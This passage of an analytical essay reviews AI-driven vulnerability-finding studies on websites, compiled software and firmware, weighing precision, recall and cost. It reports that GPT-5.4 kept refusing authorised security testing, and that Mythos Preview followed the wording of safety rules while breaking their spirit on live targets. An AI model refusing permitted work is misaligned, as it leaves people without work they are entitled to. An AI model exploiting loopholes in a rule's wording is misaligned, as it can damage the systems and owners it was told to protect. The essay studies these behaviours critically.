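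This ratio does not measure the system's precision, because Mandiant also runs the system on clients' private code, where a flaw would not normally get a public record. The CVE records cover widely used browser extensions ("web extensions", in Mandiant's words) and open-source projects. In one investigation of stolen company code, the system found more than 100 real critical vulnerabilities in two days, at least eight times the number of CVE records.

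The word "findings" is also vague. Reproducing 20,000 findings at half a day each would have taken 10,000 working days, or about 50 consultants working full-time for the ten months, so the total probably includes many hypotheses that never reached a consultant. Readers could calculate the precision of the automated stages if Mandiant published how many findings those stages confirmed and how many of those its consultants then reproduced, both of which it presumably knows.

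One of Mandiant's cases gives more direct evidence on whether the skill carries over to real targets. While imitating attackers in an exercise, Mandiant's consultants ran a client's web application code through the system. It quickly found a flaw that let them run their own commands and gave them their first access to the client's systems. However, the consultants had the source code, and Mandiant doesn't say how many such attempts failed.

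### What can replace the crash

Written rules are the easiest substitute for a crash as a sign of a flaw. CodeQL, a conventional analysis tool, turns a program into a database that people can search, for instance for every route from a web request to a dangerous function. Tellier and Vincent (2026), in *The Augmented Auditor*, point out that CodeQL gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, which a language model may not. It can also leave hundreds of routes for someone to check by hand, so they use a model to examine the routes CodeQL selects. OpenHack, a tool from the Dutch security firm Hadrian, treats matches from a rule-based scanner only as hints and requires findings to be verified separately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026).

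Mandiant also writes rules, but for its agents to read. The rules describe particular languages, frameworks and kinds of vulnerability, and are mainly meant to reduce the number of flaws the agents miss. To measure the rules' effect, Mandiant built artificial programs with seeded flaws that its consultants had shown to be exploitable. A grading agent compares the system's findings with the list of seeded flaws, and a person reviews the grades. This test could measure both precision and recall for permission flaws, but Mandiant has published neither.

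A second model can check the first one's findings. Cloudflare uses one model to search for flaws and another to try to disprove what it finds, which should reduce the risk of both making the same mistake. According to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026), Google released Mantis, an open-source checking system, because AI code scanners were reporting so many false and invented flaws. Fort's and clearbluejar's tests of AI checking gave mixed results, and those tests covered memory errors. Permission flaws could well be harder to check, because the model may have to guess the intended permission rule as well as read the code.

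Human reviewers are the best substitute where the code leaves the rule unclear, because they can ask the owner what it is, but they are also the slowest. Anthropic's confirmation rate measures the model's mistakes, so it doesn't show how often these reviewers err.

The remaining substitute is a running copy of the program, ideally with test accounts. *Chainguard Harness uses frontier AI to test running applications for vulnerabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a system sold by the software security company Chainguard. It builds a customer's application, has a model attack it, and replays each finding in a fresh copy until it works every time. Like NOVA's replay, this removes findings that worked by chance more reliably than findings based on a misunderstanding.

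ProjectDiscovery's *Everyone is finding vulns the hard part is proving them* gives a figure for false alarms. The company says that its system, Neo, which also tests running applications, found 60% more vulnerabilities than Claude Code and traditional scanners, with 80% fewer false positives. This is the company's own test on applications that AI had written, and a relative figure leaves the precision open. If a rival tool reported 100 real flaws and 400 false ones, Neo's precision would be

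160 / (160 + 80) ≈ 67%.

If the rival reported 100 real flaws and only 50 false ones, Neo's precision would be 94%. The claim also combines all kinds of flaws, so it doesn't show how well testing on a running copy of the software can determine whether an action is permitted.

A tester can answer those questions with test accounts and no source code, which matters for transfer to real-world targets. Ana needed only a login and a browser to open Ben's order, and a tester with two accounts can check for the same flaw. Hiding the source makes such a flaw harder to predict, but a tester can still confirm it this way.

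## Live websites with and without source code: the XBOW tests

Ana found the flaw in Jamlabel's shop because she was already a customer and had noticed the order number in the web address. Someone who has never used the shop must first work out what it does from its responses alone.

### What an outsider sees

An outside tester sees the shop's pages, the code that runs in the browser, and the response to each request, including how long it took. The code that checks who may open an order stays on the server, along with other customers' data, the configuration and the logs. Without the logs, the tester may not be able to tell whether the server refused a request or the request broke something, since both can return the same error page.

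Logins and rate limits are practical obstacles. When a visitor logs in, the site gives the browser a session, a temporary proof of identity that may expire within hours. A test that uses two accounts needs two live sessions, and the agent must not mix them up. Many sites also limit how fast one visitor can send requests. At one request a second, a search that needs 100,000 requests takes more than a day.

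The shop must also keep working during the test. If an agent cancels every order on the live site, real customers won't receive what they bought, so the tester has to consider what each request might change before sending it.

### XBOW's test of Mythos Preview

XBOW, which sells automated attack tests of live websites, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how the company evaluated the model. XBOW takes open-source applications with known vulnerabilities, runs the vulnerable version of each as a working website, and has its agents attack it. An agent gets 80 actions, each of which might be a command or a short script, and passes only if it produces a validated demonstration of the flaw.

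Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 when neither had the source code, and 55% fewer when both had it. Neither figure is a success rate. In April, XBOW (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 missed 18% of the known flaws on its benchmark and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. If the 42% reduction started from the same 18%, Mythos Preview missed

0.18 × (1 - 0.42) ≈ 10%,

about the same as GPT-5.5. Ziegler also reports a smaller gap between those two models than between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

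The larger percentage reduction in misses with source code doesn't necessarily mean that Mythos Preview found more extra flaws there. If source code halved Opus 4.6's miss rate to 9%, for example, a 55% reduction would be 5 percentage points, while the 42% reduction without source code was nearly 8. XBOW declared its white-box benchmark "dead" in April after testing GPT-5.5, so the 55% figure may be based on rather few missed flaws.

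The ranking also depends on cost. Mythos Preview was well ahead when models generated the same amount of text. But Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and XBOW found that giving a cheaper model more time could produce better accuracy for less money.

### Taking away the site or the source

XBOW then tested Mythos Preview without the live site. All the flaws in this benchmark are visible in the applications' source code, so a model could in principle find every one by reading it. Even so, removing the live site hurt the model's performance more than removing the source code did.

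| What the model had | Observability | Feedback from the site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and live site | The whole application | Yes | Best |
| Live site only | Only what the site returns | Yes | Second |
| Source code only | The application's code | No | Worst |

On the flaws XBOW tested, being able to try things on the live site helped the model more than being able to read the source code. Most comparisons between a laboratory and a website change both what the model can see and whether it can test its guesses, but XBOW removed one at a time. With only the source code, the model could see everything it needed to spot the flaw but couldn't send a request and learn what happened, while with only the site it saw less but could still correct its guesses.

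The separation isn't perfect, because a live site also gives the model information, such as which error a malformed request produces. The scoring also favours live access. A model that identifies the right flaw from the code still fails if it makes one small mistake in its demonstration, and it can't discover that mistake without the site. The result therefore measures finding and proving a flaw together. XBOW could have separated the two by also counting how often the model with only the source code named the right flaw.

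Mythos Preview's performance fell less than the other models' when XBOW removed access to the live site. This fits the idea, which SWE-Test left open, that models better at reading code need less feedback. But Ziegler writes that Mythos Preview "suffers greatly" without the site, so better code reading had not replaced testing on it.

In June, XBOW (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 without the source code did better than GPT-5 with it. This is some of the best evidence for the reasoning hypothesis, at least where the model can still interact with a running site.

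XBOW has a commercial interest in these conclusions, and Ziegler calls safe access to live sites "the XBOW value proposition". The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check how XBOW chose the flaws. The flaws were already known, so a model may have read about some of them during training. The websites were also copies, so mistakes couldn't harm customers or disturb a site's owner. The test measures the effect of losing source code fairly well, but not how an agent performs when its mistakes can do harm.

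The security firm Doyensec compared XBOW's product with one from its competitor Aikido, which sponsored the study. Doyensec checked every finding by hand, according to Carettoni (2026) in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*. Aikido's product reads the source code before testing a running application, while XBOW's worked only from outside. Aikido reports that its product found 49 verified vulnerabilities and XBOW's found 31 in the same two open-source applications, at the same $4,000 price. The rate of false reports was 4% for Aikido and 3% for XBOW.

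This agrees with XBOW's finding that testing a live site works better with its source code than without, but the products differ in many other ways. The small overlap in their findings is more revealing. Both products were accurate, but only three findings were common to XBOW's 31 and Aikido's 49, so each missed most of what the other found.

Source code gives a tester a list of places to look. In a July newsletter, PentesterLab (2026) describes a trial on an unpublished flaw in the network-management application phpIPAM. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours, while a simple scaffold that took a local model through the code file by file found it every time. A tester without the source code has no such list and can't know which parts of a website remain untested.

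### Judging which commands are safe

XBOW also asked models whether particular scripts were safe to run without affecting the target site. Its staff had chosen borderline cases and labelled them by hand. Mythos Preview judged 77.8% of them correctly and Opus 4.6 judged 81.2%. The small Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, but XBOW had tuned the instructions for it.

Ziegler attributes the weaker result to Mythos Preview's literal reading of the rules. Some scripts broke the spirit of a rule without breaking its wording, and Opus 4.6 gave more weight to the spirit than Mythos Preview did. A literal reading matters on a production site because nobody can list in advance everything an agent shouldn't do. For example, Jamlabel's owner might forbid deleting orders but not think to forbid changing every delivery address.

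The gap of 3.4 points is small, and neither score is good enough for an agent that works alone. If a search involved ten such borderline scripts and the errors were independent, Mythos Preview would judge all ten correctly with probability

0.778^10 ≈ 0.08,

and Opus 4.6 with probability 0.12. Some of the errors would merely stop a harmless script. Most scripts in a real search are also less ambiguous than these, so the figures exaggerate the everyday risk. They do suggest that skill at finding flaws doesn't bring equal skill at avoiding damage, and that a live test needs a separate check on what the agent is about to do.

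Commercial products already differ in how their testing affects the target application and its surroundings. Aikido quotes Doyensec's conclusion that Aikido's product had an advantage over XBOW's in this respect.

### XBOW's record on HackerOne

A year earlier, XBOW had tested its system on other companies' live websites through HackerOne, which hosts many bug bounty programmes. In these programmes, companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems under published rules and often pay for valid reports. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the system worked without source code or inside knowledge and had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard by June 2025.

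To do this, XBOW had to replace some of what a laboratory supplies, so it uses "validators" that check each finding automatically. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, a separate browser opens the page and checks whether the test code ran. This check doesn't require access to the server. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt arguing against trusting language models to verify flaws, although XBOW says some of its validators use them.

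XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. It gives these outcomes:

| Outcome by June 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved, meaning the company dealt with the flaw | 130 |
| Triaged, meaning the company accepted the report but had not resolved it | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, meaning the company saw nothing it needed to fix | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

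Lbath and colleagues summarise this as 72% of 886 closed reports judged genuine. The 886 are the reports in the first five rows, though a triaged report isn't really closed. The 72% adds together the resolved, triaged and duplicate reports:

(130 + 303 + 208) / 886 ≈ 72%.

This denominator suits a measure of how often XBOW was right, because it leaves out reports that nobody had judged. The measure counts duplicates as successes, as Anthropic's confirmation rate does. Counting only flaws that were new to the companies, which excludes duplicates, lowers the share to 433 of 886, or 49%.

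The other common figure is 12%, the share of all submissions that companies had resolved by then (130 of about 1,060). It depends on how quickly companies fix problems as well as on the quality of the reports. XBOW says most of the triaged reports were in programmes that acknowledged the problem and took it no further. The 12% is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, but it is closer to what the reports had achieved for the websites' users.

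If all 158 unjudged reports proved genuine, the 72% would rise to 77%, and if none did, it would fall to 61%. These reports may well differ from the judged ones, because companies don't handle reports in a random order. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, for example, staff should deal with the most severe new reports first, then close duplicates and invalid reports, and then work through the rest.

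XBOW also claims in its post that the programmes confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own table lists 245 reports as informative or not applicable. Some of those may still describe real flaws, because several programmes exclude certain kinds of flaw or any flaw in another company's product. XBOW's team withdrew most of the 36 not-applicable reports itself.

People were more involved than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. XBOW's security team reviewed the system's reports before submitting them, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required, so the 72% reflects the work of both the system and its reviewers. Lbath and colleagues note this review. They date the first vulnerability discovery without human intervention to June 2025, or to August 2025 if XBOW's record is excluded.

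Staff also helped to interpret the programmes' rules, though not always successfully. One programme removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners. XBOW then ranked the hundreds of thousands of possible targets by signs such as login forms, protective filters and the number of reachable addresses, and concentrated on the promising ones. This was sensible, but it means the record doesn't show how the system would do on a website chosen at random, or how many flaws it missed on the sites it searched.

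Despite those limits, the HackerOne record is stronger evidence of transfer than the private benchmark. The companies ran the websites and judged the reports, and XBOW's agents found hundreds of previously unreported flaws without seeing the server's code.

### Writing down the procedure

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) reports white-box and black-box tests by researchers at SuperIntel, which builds AI models for security. In the white-box test, models classified single functions in C, Java and Python as vulnerable or sound. General-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the sound functions.

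The black-box test used five web applications with 118 known flaws, which the researchers ran on their own machines. The agents had valid user accounts but no source code. Because this test used different programs and a different task, subtracting one result from the other doesn't measure how much worse the agents do without the code. Dahiya and colleagues designed the five applications to be tested with or without source code, so giving the same agents the code would be a natural next experiment.

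The black-box test is more useful for what it shows about scaffolds. All four rows come from runs with Claude Code:

| What the agent had | Flaws found, of 118 |
|---|---|
| A plain prompt | 17 (14%) |
| A plain prompt with browser and web-testing tools | 36 (31%) |
| The same tools with written testing procedures | 83 (70%) |
| Procedures with fixed checks, without the extra tools | 68 (58%) |

These totals are sums of the paper's counts for each application. The paper's summary gives lower shares for the first two rows, 4–8% and 10–19%, which don't match those counts. The rows rank in the same order with either set of figures.

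The tools helped much less alone than with procedures. With only the tools, the agents tried addresses haphazardly and lost track of their logins. The procedures gave them named accounts and a separate routine for each kind of flaw. To look for Ana's trick, the agents ran a two-account test at one address after another, and reported a flaw only if the response contained the other user's data and an ordinary response didn't. They took the addresses from the application's specification, which lists the requests it accepts. An outsider may not have that specification.

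The choice of model affected the results considerably, although Dahiya and colleagues conclude that methodology matters more than model size. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same procedures, found 48 of the 118 flaws and made 45 false reports. In longer runs it lost track of the task and began testing addresses at random. GPT-5.4 couldn't reliably finish because it kept refusing the work as a security risk.

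In the version with fixed checks, those checks make the final decision instead of the language model. Dahiya and colleagues write in one place that this version cannot produce false positives, and in another that its false-positive rate is below 20%. The second claim is more plausible, because a fixed rule can make the same mistake every time. On Mercury, an online marketplace, this version found all 18 flaws in the five categories the paper lists for it, and missed the marketplace's other 14. Procedures probably help most with the kinds of flaw their writers had in mind.

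SuperIntel built the applications, the procedures and some of the models, so the procedures may fit these five applications unusually well. A plain prompt missed 86% of the flaws in them, while Opus 4.6 in XBOW's scaffold missed 18% of the flaws in XBOW's benchmark. The flaws and models differed, so the gap doesn't measure the value of XBOW's tools. Still, a low score from a plain prompt on a hidden website is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

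### A two-person hackbot

Individuals can now build the scaffold for such work without a company. *We built a hackbot* (Thacker and JD, 2026) describes an agent that two people, one of them a full-time cardiologist, built to search bug bounty targets around the clock. Both were experienced bug hunters who had already written detailed instructions for Claude Code. They count 126 vulnerabilities in about five months and list 88 of them as high or critical severity.

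The instructions had worked well on Thacker and JD's own computers, where they watched the agent and redirected it when it went off track. When they left it running in the cloud overnight, it used a quarter of their token budget and filled a dashboard with mostly worthless reports. The two realised that they had been giving the agent feedback without noticing.

Their first remedy was to log every command, request and conclusion. They call this observability, meaning how well they can see what the agent is doing, not how much of a website the agent can see. In the logs, they saw that the agent abandoned a target after about twenty minutes and accepted the first plausible explanation for whatever it saw. When they made it keep investigating weak signs of a vulnerability, it wasted hours on sites with almost nothing to attack. A second agent now decides whether to continue or move on.

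About 80% of the findings were false at first. Thacker and JD added an agent whose only job was to disprove them, and the false share fell to about 60%. If the agent kept every real finding, a list of 100 findings with 20 real ones would shrink to 50, which means the agent would have removed 50 of the 80 false findings.

Logging in used more resources than any other problem. Many sites try to block automated logins, and at one point the hackbot used 80% of its tokens trying to get in. Its builders solved this by giving a separate agent the job of keeping sessions alive. They say this change improved the quality of the hackbot's findings more than anything else, including better models or instructions, because most of the serious permission flaws were unreachable without an account. The models and tools also improved during those months, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from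 the separate agent.

Aikido argues that permission flaws can only be found by someone who understands the application from the inside. The hackbot's results count against the strong form of that claim, since it found many permission flaws on sites whose server code it never saw. This is partly because websites send some of their code to the browser. Several of the finds began with the agent reading that code, which is something the models are good at.

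Of the 126 reports, companies had accepted 77 or were still reviewing them, closed 35 as duplicates and dismissed 14. Thacker and JD count the 77 and the 35 duplicates as confirmed real, or 89% of the total, although reports still in review are not confirmed. They also say they can point the hackbot at a target and walk away, which is hard to reconcile with a list of findings that was 60% false. At that rate, 112 real findings would have come with about 168 false ones, but only 14 reports were dismissed, so somebody must have removed most of the false findings before submission. In the account, people also share credit with the agent for some of the most serious finds.

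The 89% and XBOW's 72% therefore both apply to reports that people had already filtered. Some people filter less carefully, and HackerOne's *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* reports an increase in invented vulnerabilities that are hard to tell from genuine ones. HackerOne has started building its own validators.

Proving a flaw also took more care on live sites. To demonstrate some of the flaws that allowed changes to other people's data, the testers changed a stored value on a working service and then restored it. The service held the altered value in the meantime, which would not matter in a laboratory.

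Rebuilding the missing conditions seems to have been profitable, since Thacker and JD say a skilled person can now spend hundreds of dollars on tokens and earn thousands in bounties. But a profitable search can still miss nearly all of an application's vulnerabilities. In an earlier newsletter, Thacker guessed that the hackbots of the time could find "maybe" 1% of the vulnerabilities in a well-defended live application, mostly simple ones that were easy to verify. Today's systems are probably better, but bounty records can't show what share they find.

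## Compiled software and device firmware: the Forescout and Finite State studies

People who buy a compiled program get a full copy of it, while visitors to a website don't get all of the site's code. Buyers can take the program apart and crash it thousands of times without disturbing anyone, but they can't easily read it. Those who buy a router or an industrial controller also have its software, if they can extract it, but they may struggle to run it anywhere except on the device.

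### What compiling removes

A compiler turns source code into a binary, a file of instructions for a processor, and discards most of what programmers wrote to help people read the code. Companies often strip the binary as well, which deletes any names the compiler left in. A decompiler turns a binary back into something that resembles source code, but it can only approximate what the compiler discarded.

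| Jamlabel's source code | The stripped binary | The decompiler's version |
|---|---|---|
| A variable named "title" | A location in memory | An invented name, such as "param_2" |
| A space for exactly 40 characters | Instructions that use some nearby memory | A guess at the size, based on how the program uses it |
| A yes-or-no field for the gift box | One byte | A small number with no stated meaning |
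| A function named "copy label" | A block of instructions | A function with a number for a name |

Wrong guesses about size are especially troublesome when searching for memory errors. Suppose the decompiler splits Jamlabel's 40-character space into two spaces of 20 because one part of the program uses the second half separately. A model analyzing this version reports a flaw when a 30-character title goes into a space for 20, although the title fits in the real space. If the decompiler instead merges the 40-character space with 16 characters of unrelated memory beside it, the 49-character gift label seems to fit into 56, and the model misses the real flaw. The second mistake is worse because running the program can expose a false report, but nobody tests for a flaw that the model never reported.

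*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) compares decompiled code with a lower-level translation of the binary that records each use of memory more precisely. The decompiled code is short enough to follow but makes it unclear which piece of memory the program is using. The lower-level translation keeps that information but includes so much bookkeeping that a model struggles to follow the logic.

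Some compiled products lose much less. Programs built with Microsoft's .NET system, for example, often keep the names of their functions. Jaiswal's *Pre-auth RCE in DELMIA Apriso* describes how Hacktron, an AI code reviewer, found a critical flaw in factory-management software by reading decompiled .NET code. The flaw has a CVE record with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Hacktron's makers, who sell the tool, told it which kind of flaw to look for and chose a program they had audited before. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the tool would search unaided, but it shows that some "closed-source" programs are almost as readable as open ones.

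### Why devices are hard to run

Suppose Jamlabel's makers also sell a label printer. When the printer starts, its firmware requests the print head's temperature and waits for a reply. A laptop has no print head, so firmware running on one waits forever and never reaches the code that reads labels. Someone has to write an emulator that supplies a believable temperature and also imitates the paper sensor, the motor and the network chip. If the emulator gets one of these wrong, the firmware may crash in a way it wouldn't on a real printer, or stop before it reaches the flaw.

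Many routers run a version of Linux, so a searcher can often run parts of their software while imitating less of the hardware. Bare-metal firmware is tied more closely to its hardware, and Muench and colleagues found that it may also keep running after a memory error. Some manufacturers encrypt their firmware, so a searcher has to get past the encryption before reading any code. *Firmware Archaeology Toolset*, from the industrial device security company Nozomi Networks, describes an AI-assisted project that started from encrypted firmware.

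Testing on the real device avoids the need for an emulator, but mistakes can do permanent damage. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one WAGO industrial controller to another model. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended by bricking the controller, leaving it unable to work. Searching for a new flaw usually involves many more failed attempts than adapting a known exploit, and each attempt on real hardware could brick the device.

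### Forescout's ten network stacks

Forescout has also measured the cost of working without source code. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company published a study of ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Manufacturers build the same stack into many products, so one flaw can affect industrial equipment, medical devices and office networks. Forescout had the source code for some of the stacks and only the compiled software for others.

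Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes the method. Conventional scanners first flagged suspicious patterns in the code. Agents built on Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit that code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger each flaw, and the researchers could guide it.

The system produced 362 initial findings, or 312 after the researchers removed duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of them, and 66 of those were new. Its precision was therefore

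99 / 312 ≈ 32%.

For recall, Forescout used 82 vulnerabilities that people already knew about, of which the system found 33:

33 / 82 ≈ 40%.

This figure probably overstates how well the system finds flaws. The researchers wrote 32 scanning rules from records of their earlier investigations, for mistakes such as copying too much data into a space in memory. Seven of the ten stacks came from those same investigations. If some of the 82 known flaws shaped the rules, those flaws were easier for the system to find. The system did worst on flaws of logic or design, such as supposedly random values that an attacker could predict.

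If it found unknown flaws at the same 40% rate, the 66 it found would be part of a total of about 164 in the ten stacks, leaving nearly 100 undiscovered. The true number could easily be higher, because the rules cover only the kinds of mistake Forescout already knew to look for.

The 66 new flaws show that the rules could find more than known bugs. Forescout had noticed years earlier that programmers of network stacks repeat each other's mistakes, and it called the bugs "almost predictable" in its review of Project Memoria, its large study of such software. Rules are well suited to finding familiar mistakes in similar software, but a company that had not already studied such software would have to start without them.

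#### Ninety hours against nine months

The search took about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of validation. Forescout compares these 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in Project Memoria. If one person did that work full-time, it took about 1,560 hours, or 17 times as long.

The comparison leaves out the work of building the new system, including writing the rules, setting up environments to run the software and refining the agents' instructions. Project Memoria also covered 14 stacks, only seven of which appear in the new study. Slides from a 2023 talk at SACMAT, a security conference, list fuzzing among the project's methods, so its researchers were not only reading code by hand. Some of what they learned during Project Memoria's nine months went into the new system's 32 rules, so the 90-hour figure partly depends on that earlier work.

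Forescout's published figure of $2.58 per finding, which Infosecurity Magazine repeats, is well below the cost per confirmed flaw. It divides the $935 cost of automated code inspection by all 362 initial findings, including duplicates and false reports. Adding the estimated cost of the tests that ran the software brings the total for models to between $1,200 and $2,300, or about $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, 80 hours of validation would add $8,000, or another $81 per flaw, which is several times the cost of the models.

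#### The price of missing source code

The system could still search without the source code, but inspecting a compiled target cost about six times as much as inspecting source code and took about twice as long. This supports the rebuilding hypothesis. Help Net Security adds that reconstructing the code can introduce errors that cause false alarms.

Even at six times the cost, compiled stacks may still be cheap to examine. If three of the ten stacks were compiled and all ten were about the same size, the $935 would work out to roughly $37 for each stack with source code and $224 for each without. That difference would deter few attackers or defenders.

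But the sixfold figure covers only the automated inspection. Neither Help Net Security nor Infosecurity Magazine reports how the 99 confirmed flaws, or the 80 hours of validation, were divided between source and compiled targets. If compiled targets produced more false alarms, people would have spent longer rejecting them, and each real flaw would have cost more than six times as much to find as one in source code. The source and compiled stacks were also different programs, so some of the difference may come from their size or complexity. Forescout could have separated the effect of missing source code from these differences by compiling one of its open-source stacks and searching it again without the source.

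Forescout sells security for connected devices, so it benefits from news that their flaws are numerous and cheap to find. But its results have some outside support. Siemens has identified affected building controllers in three product lines, and several projects have issued fixes. Forescout reported to developers only the 54 of the 66 new flaws that it believed still affected the latest versions, so the other 12 may exist only in older copies. Those can still matter, because people use devices for years without updating them. In one investigation, the system found seven more flaws specific to a wireless access point whose maker had gone out of business.

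### Finite State's 802 candidates

Forescout's researchers confirmed about a third of their candidates. Finite State, which sells security testing for devices, demonstrated a much smaller share of its candidates in a larger set of firmware. It announced its figures in a press release shortly before a conference talk in November 2026. Over six months, its researchers used language models to search 35 firmware images (complete copies of a device's software) from routers, industrial controllers, car electronics and bare-metal devices.

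After an initial check, 802 candidates for command or code injection remained. The researchers demonstrated 68 of these against the software that the manufacturers had shipped:

68 / 802 ≈ 8.5%.

They also exploited several memory errors, bringing the total to more than 140. The press release doesn't give the number of memory-error candidates they started with, so a success rate can't be calculated from that total.

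Some of the other 734 candidates are probably false, because the decompiled code was misleading or another part of the firmware blocks the attack. Others may be real flaws in code that the researchers couldn't get to run. On a working device, a tester can confirm command injection fairly easily by checking whether the command ran. But when a device won't start in an emulator, neither a real flaw nor a false one produces a result, so the tester can't tell them apart.

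The share demonstrated is the share of candidates that are real, multiplied by the share of the real ones that the researchers could demonstrate. Many combinations give 8.5%:

| Share of real flaws that researchers could demonstrate | Share of candidates that would be real |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 25% | 34% |
| 10% | 85% |

Only the product is known, so the 8.5% is a lower limit on precision. In the third row, Finite State's candidates would be about as reliable as Forescout's. Poor emulation alone could therefore account for the gap between the two studies, though this doesn't show that it did. Forescout also accepted some findings after a combination of testing and review, while all 68 of Finite State's findings had a repeatable demonstration.

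A breakdown by type of device would help to settle this. If the researchers demonstrated a third of the candidates on Linux routers and almost none on bare-metal devices, emulation would be the likely cause. If the share was low even on routers that ran well in emulation, the model was probably reporting many false positives. Finite State does list emulation, complicated conditions for triggering a flaw, and hardware without established testing tools among the practical barriers.

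Surprisingly, the researchers measured no benefit from "reachability hints", which identify the code that an outsider's input can reach. They had expected the hints to improve the search, and Cloudflare considers tracing that input the most important stage of its own system. However, Cloudflare works from readable code, while hints taken from a binary may contain the decompiler's mistakes. Alternatively, the models may have been able to work out the same information without the hints.

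Finite State has a clear interest in the message that finding a flaw is easier than proving it, because its *Proving Ground* advertises AI testing of compiled firmware in which researchers prove every finding. That interest doesn't make the figure of 68 of 802 wrong, and a company that only wanted to advertise its AI would probably have led with a more flattering number.

### Mythos Preview on closed-source programs

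Anthropic makes more ambitious claims about compiled software but gives far fewer numbers. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems and built exploits for some of them. The results included ways to crash servers remotely, firmware flaws that gave the researchers full control of a phone, and chains of flaws that gave an ordinary desktop account full control of the computer.

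The model reconstructed source code from each stripped binary, then searched the two together for vulnerabilities. The researchers call the reconstructed code "plausible"; it may resemble the original without matching it. They asked the model to check its findings against the binary where appropriate, which should catch some false alarms caused by mistakes in the reconstruction. Otherwise they ran the search much as they had on open-source code, with many attempts on each program. They worked entirely offline and followed each company's bug bounty rules.

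The phone flaws matter most here because phone firmware is closed and hard to inspect, and full control of a phone is a stronger result than a suspicious line in decompiled code. But Carlini and colleagues don't report how many programs they searched, how many candidate flaws were false, or what the work cost. In April, none of the phone flaws had a public fix, so the researchers published only cryptographic fingerprints of two documents.

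Their account is therefore decent evidence that the model can find serious flaws without the original source code, but almost no evidence of how often it does. Anthropic could fairly easily measure how much worse the model does without source code by rerunning its OSS-Fuzz test with the compiled programs stripped and the source hidden.

### What Veritas gains by running the binary

Zheng and colleagues did something close to this on a small scale, using 20 known memory errors from 10 open-source projects. Like Jamlabel's flaw, each error let a program read or write outside its permitted space. They compiled the programs and stripped them. Their system, Veritas, was given only the binaries, while several of the systems they compared it with had access to the source code.

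Veritas works in three stages. Conventional analysis first traces data from an outsider's input to the places where the program uses memory. A language model, GPT-5.4, then checks each route for possible memory access outside the program's allotted space. Finally, other agents build an input, run the binary in a debugger and look for evidence that the flaw is real. They use a memory checker that works without source code and provides part of what a sanitizer would.

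| System | What it could read | Known flaws found, of 20 | False reports in seven program versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Source | 7 | 186 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Source | 5 | 24 |
| Claude Code with instructions for code review | Source | 5 | 77 |
| Claude Code with instructions and tools for binaries | Stripped binary | 5 | 10 |
| Veritas | Stripped binary | 18 | 0 |

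The setup in the fourth row used the same binaries and analysis tools as Veritas but found 13 fewer flaws. Access to the tools was not enough, much as in Dahiya and colleagues' website tests. The two setups also used different models, but Codex used the same GPT-5.4 as Veritas, had the source code, and still found only five flaws.

In one example of a missed flaw, a program reserves memory for a list in which each item takes eight bytes. If the number of items is enormous, multiplying it by eight produces a number too large to store, which wraps round to a small one. The program then reserves too little space and writes past the end. Claude Code found the right code in the source but rejected the flaw because it overlooked the multiplication and treated the amount of memory reserved and the number of items written as equivalent. Veritas kept track of the multiplication and then confirmed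 the bad write by running the program.

The first stage also reduces how much the model has to read. Other systems collect context by following function calls, as Heelan and OpenAnt did to a depth of three. At that depth, Zheng and colleagues captured all the relevant functions for 17 of the 20 flaws, but included an average of 269 functions. Veritas instead follows the data, which often passes between functions that never call each other. It captured all the relevant functions for all 20 flaws, with an average of about five functions.

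In its final stage, Veritas runs the program to remove false alarms. In seven of the program versions, the model produced 623 candidates, including all nine known flaws in those versions. The final stage tested every candidate and let no false ones through. In the other versions, the researchers tested a sample of 334 candidates and found two false reports. The final stage takes about 90% of the time Veritas spends on each candidate, close to the share of Forescout's 90 hours that went to validation.

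#### How far the result carries

Veritas costs much more to run than its rivals. It produced an average of 188 candidates per program, and finding and testing each one cost about $2.09, so a full search would cost roughly $390. Claude Code cost about $20 per program. For the price of one Veritas search, a tester could run Claude Code 19 times, which might find several more flaws. Zheng and colleagues compare the cost per candidate but not what the systems find on equal budgets.

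They also count any report that doesn't match a known flaw as false, so some of Claude Code's 186 "false" reports could be real flaws that nobody had recorded. However, 131 of them came from a single program, and those look more like false alarms.

The test programs were easier to analyse than most commercial software. Zheng and colleagues turned off the compiler's optimisation, which rearranges code to make it faster but also makes it harder to reconstruct. They also kept only flaws for which the binary retained enough structure to check the answer. Every program ran on an ordinary computer, so the test avoided the emulation problem that may have hindered Finite State. Because the 90% recall was measured on only 20 flaws, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%, even on similar programs.

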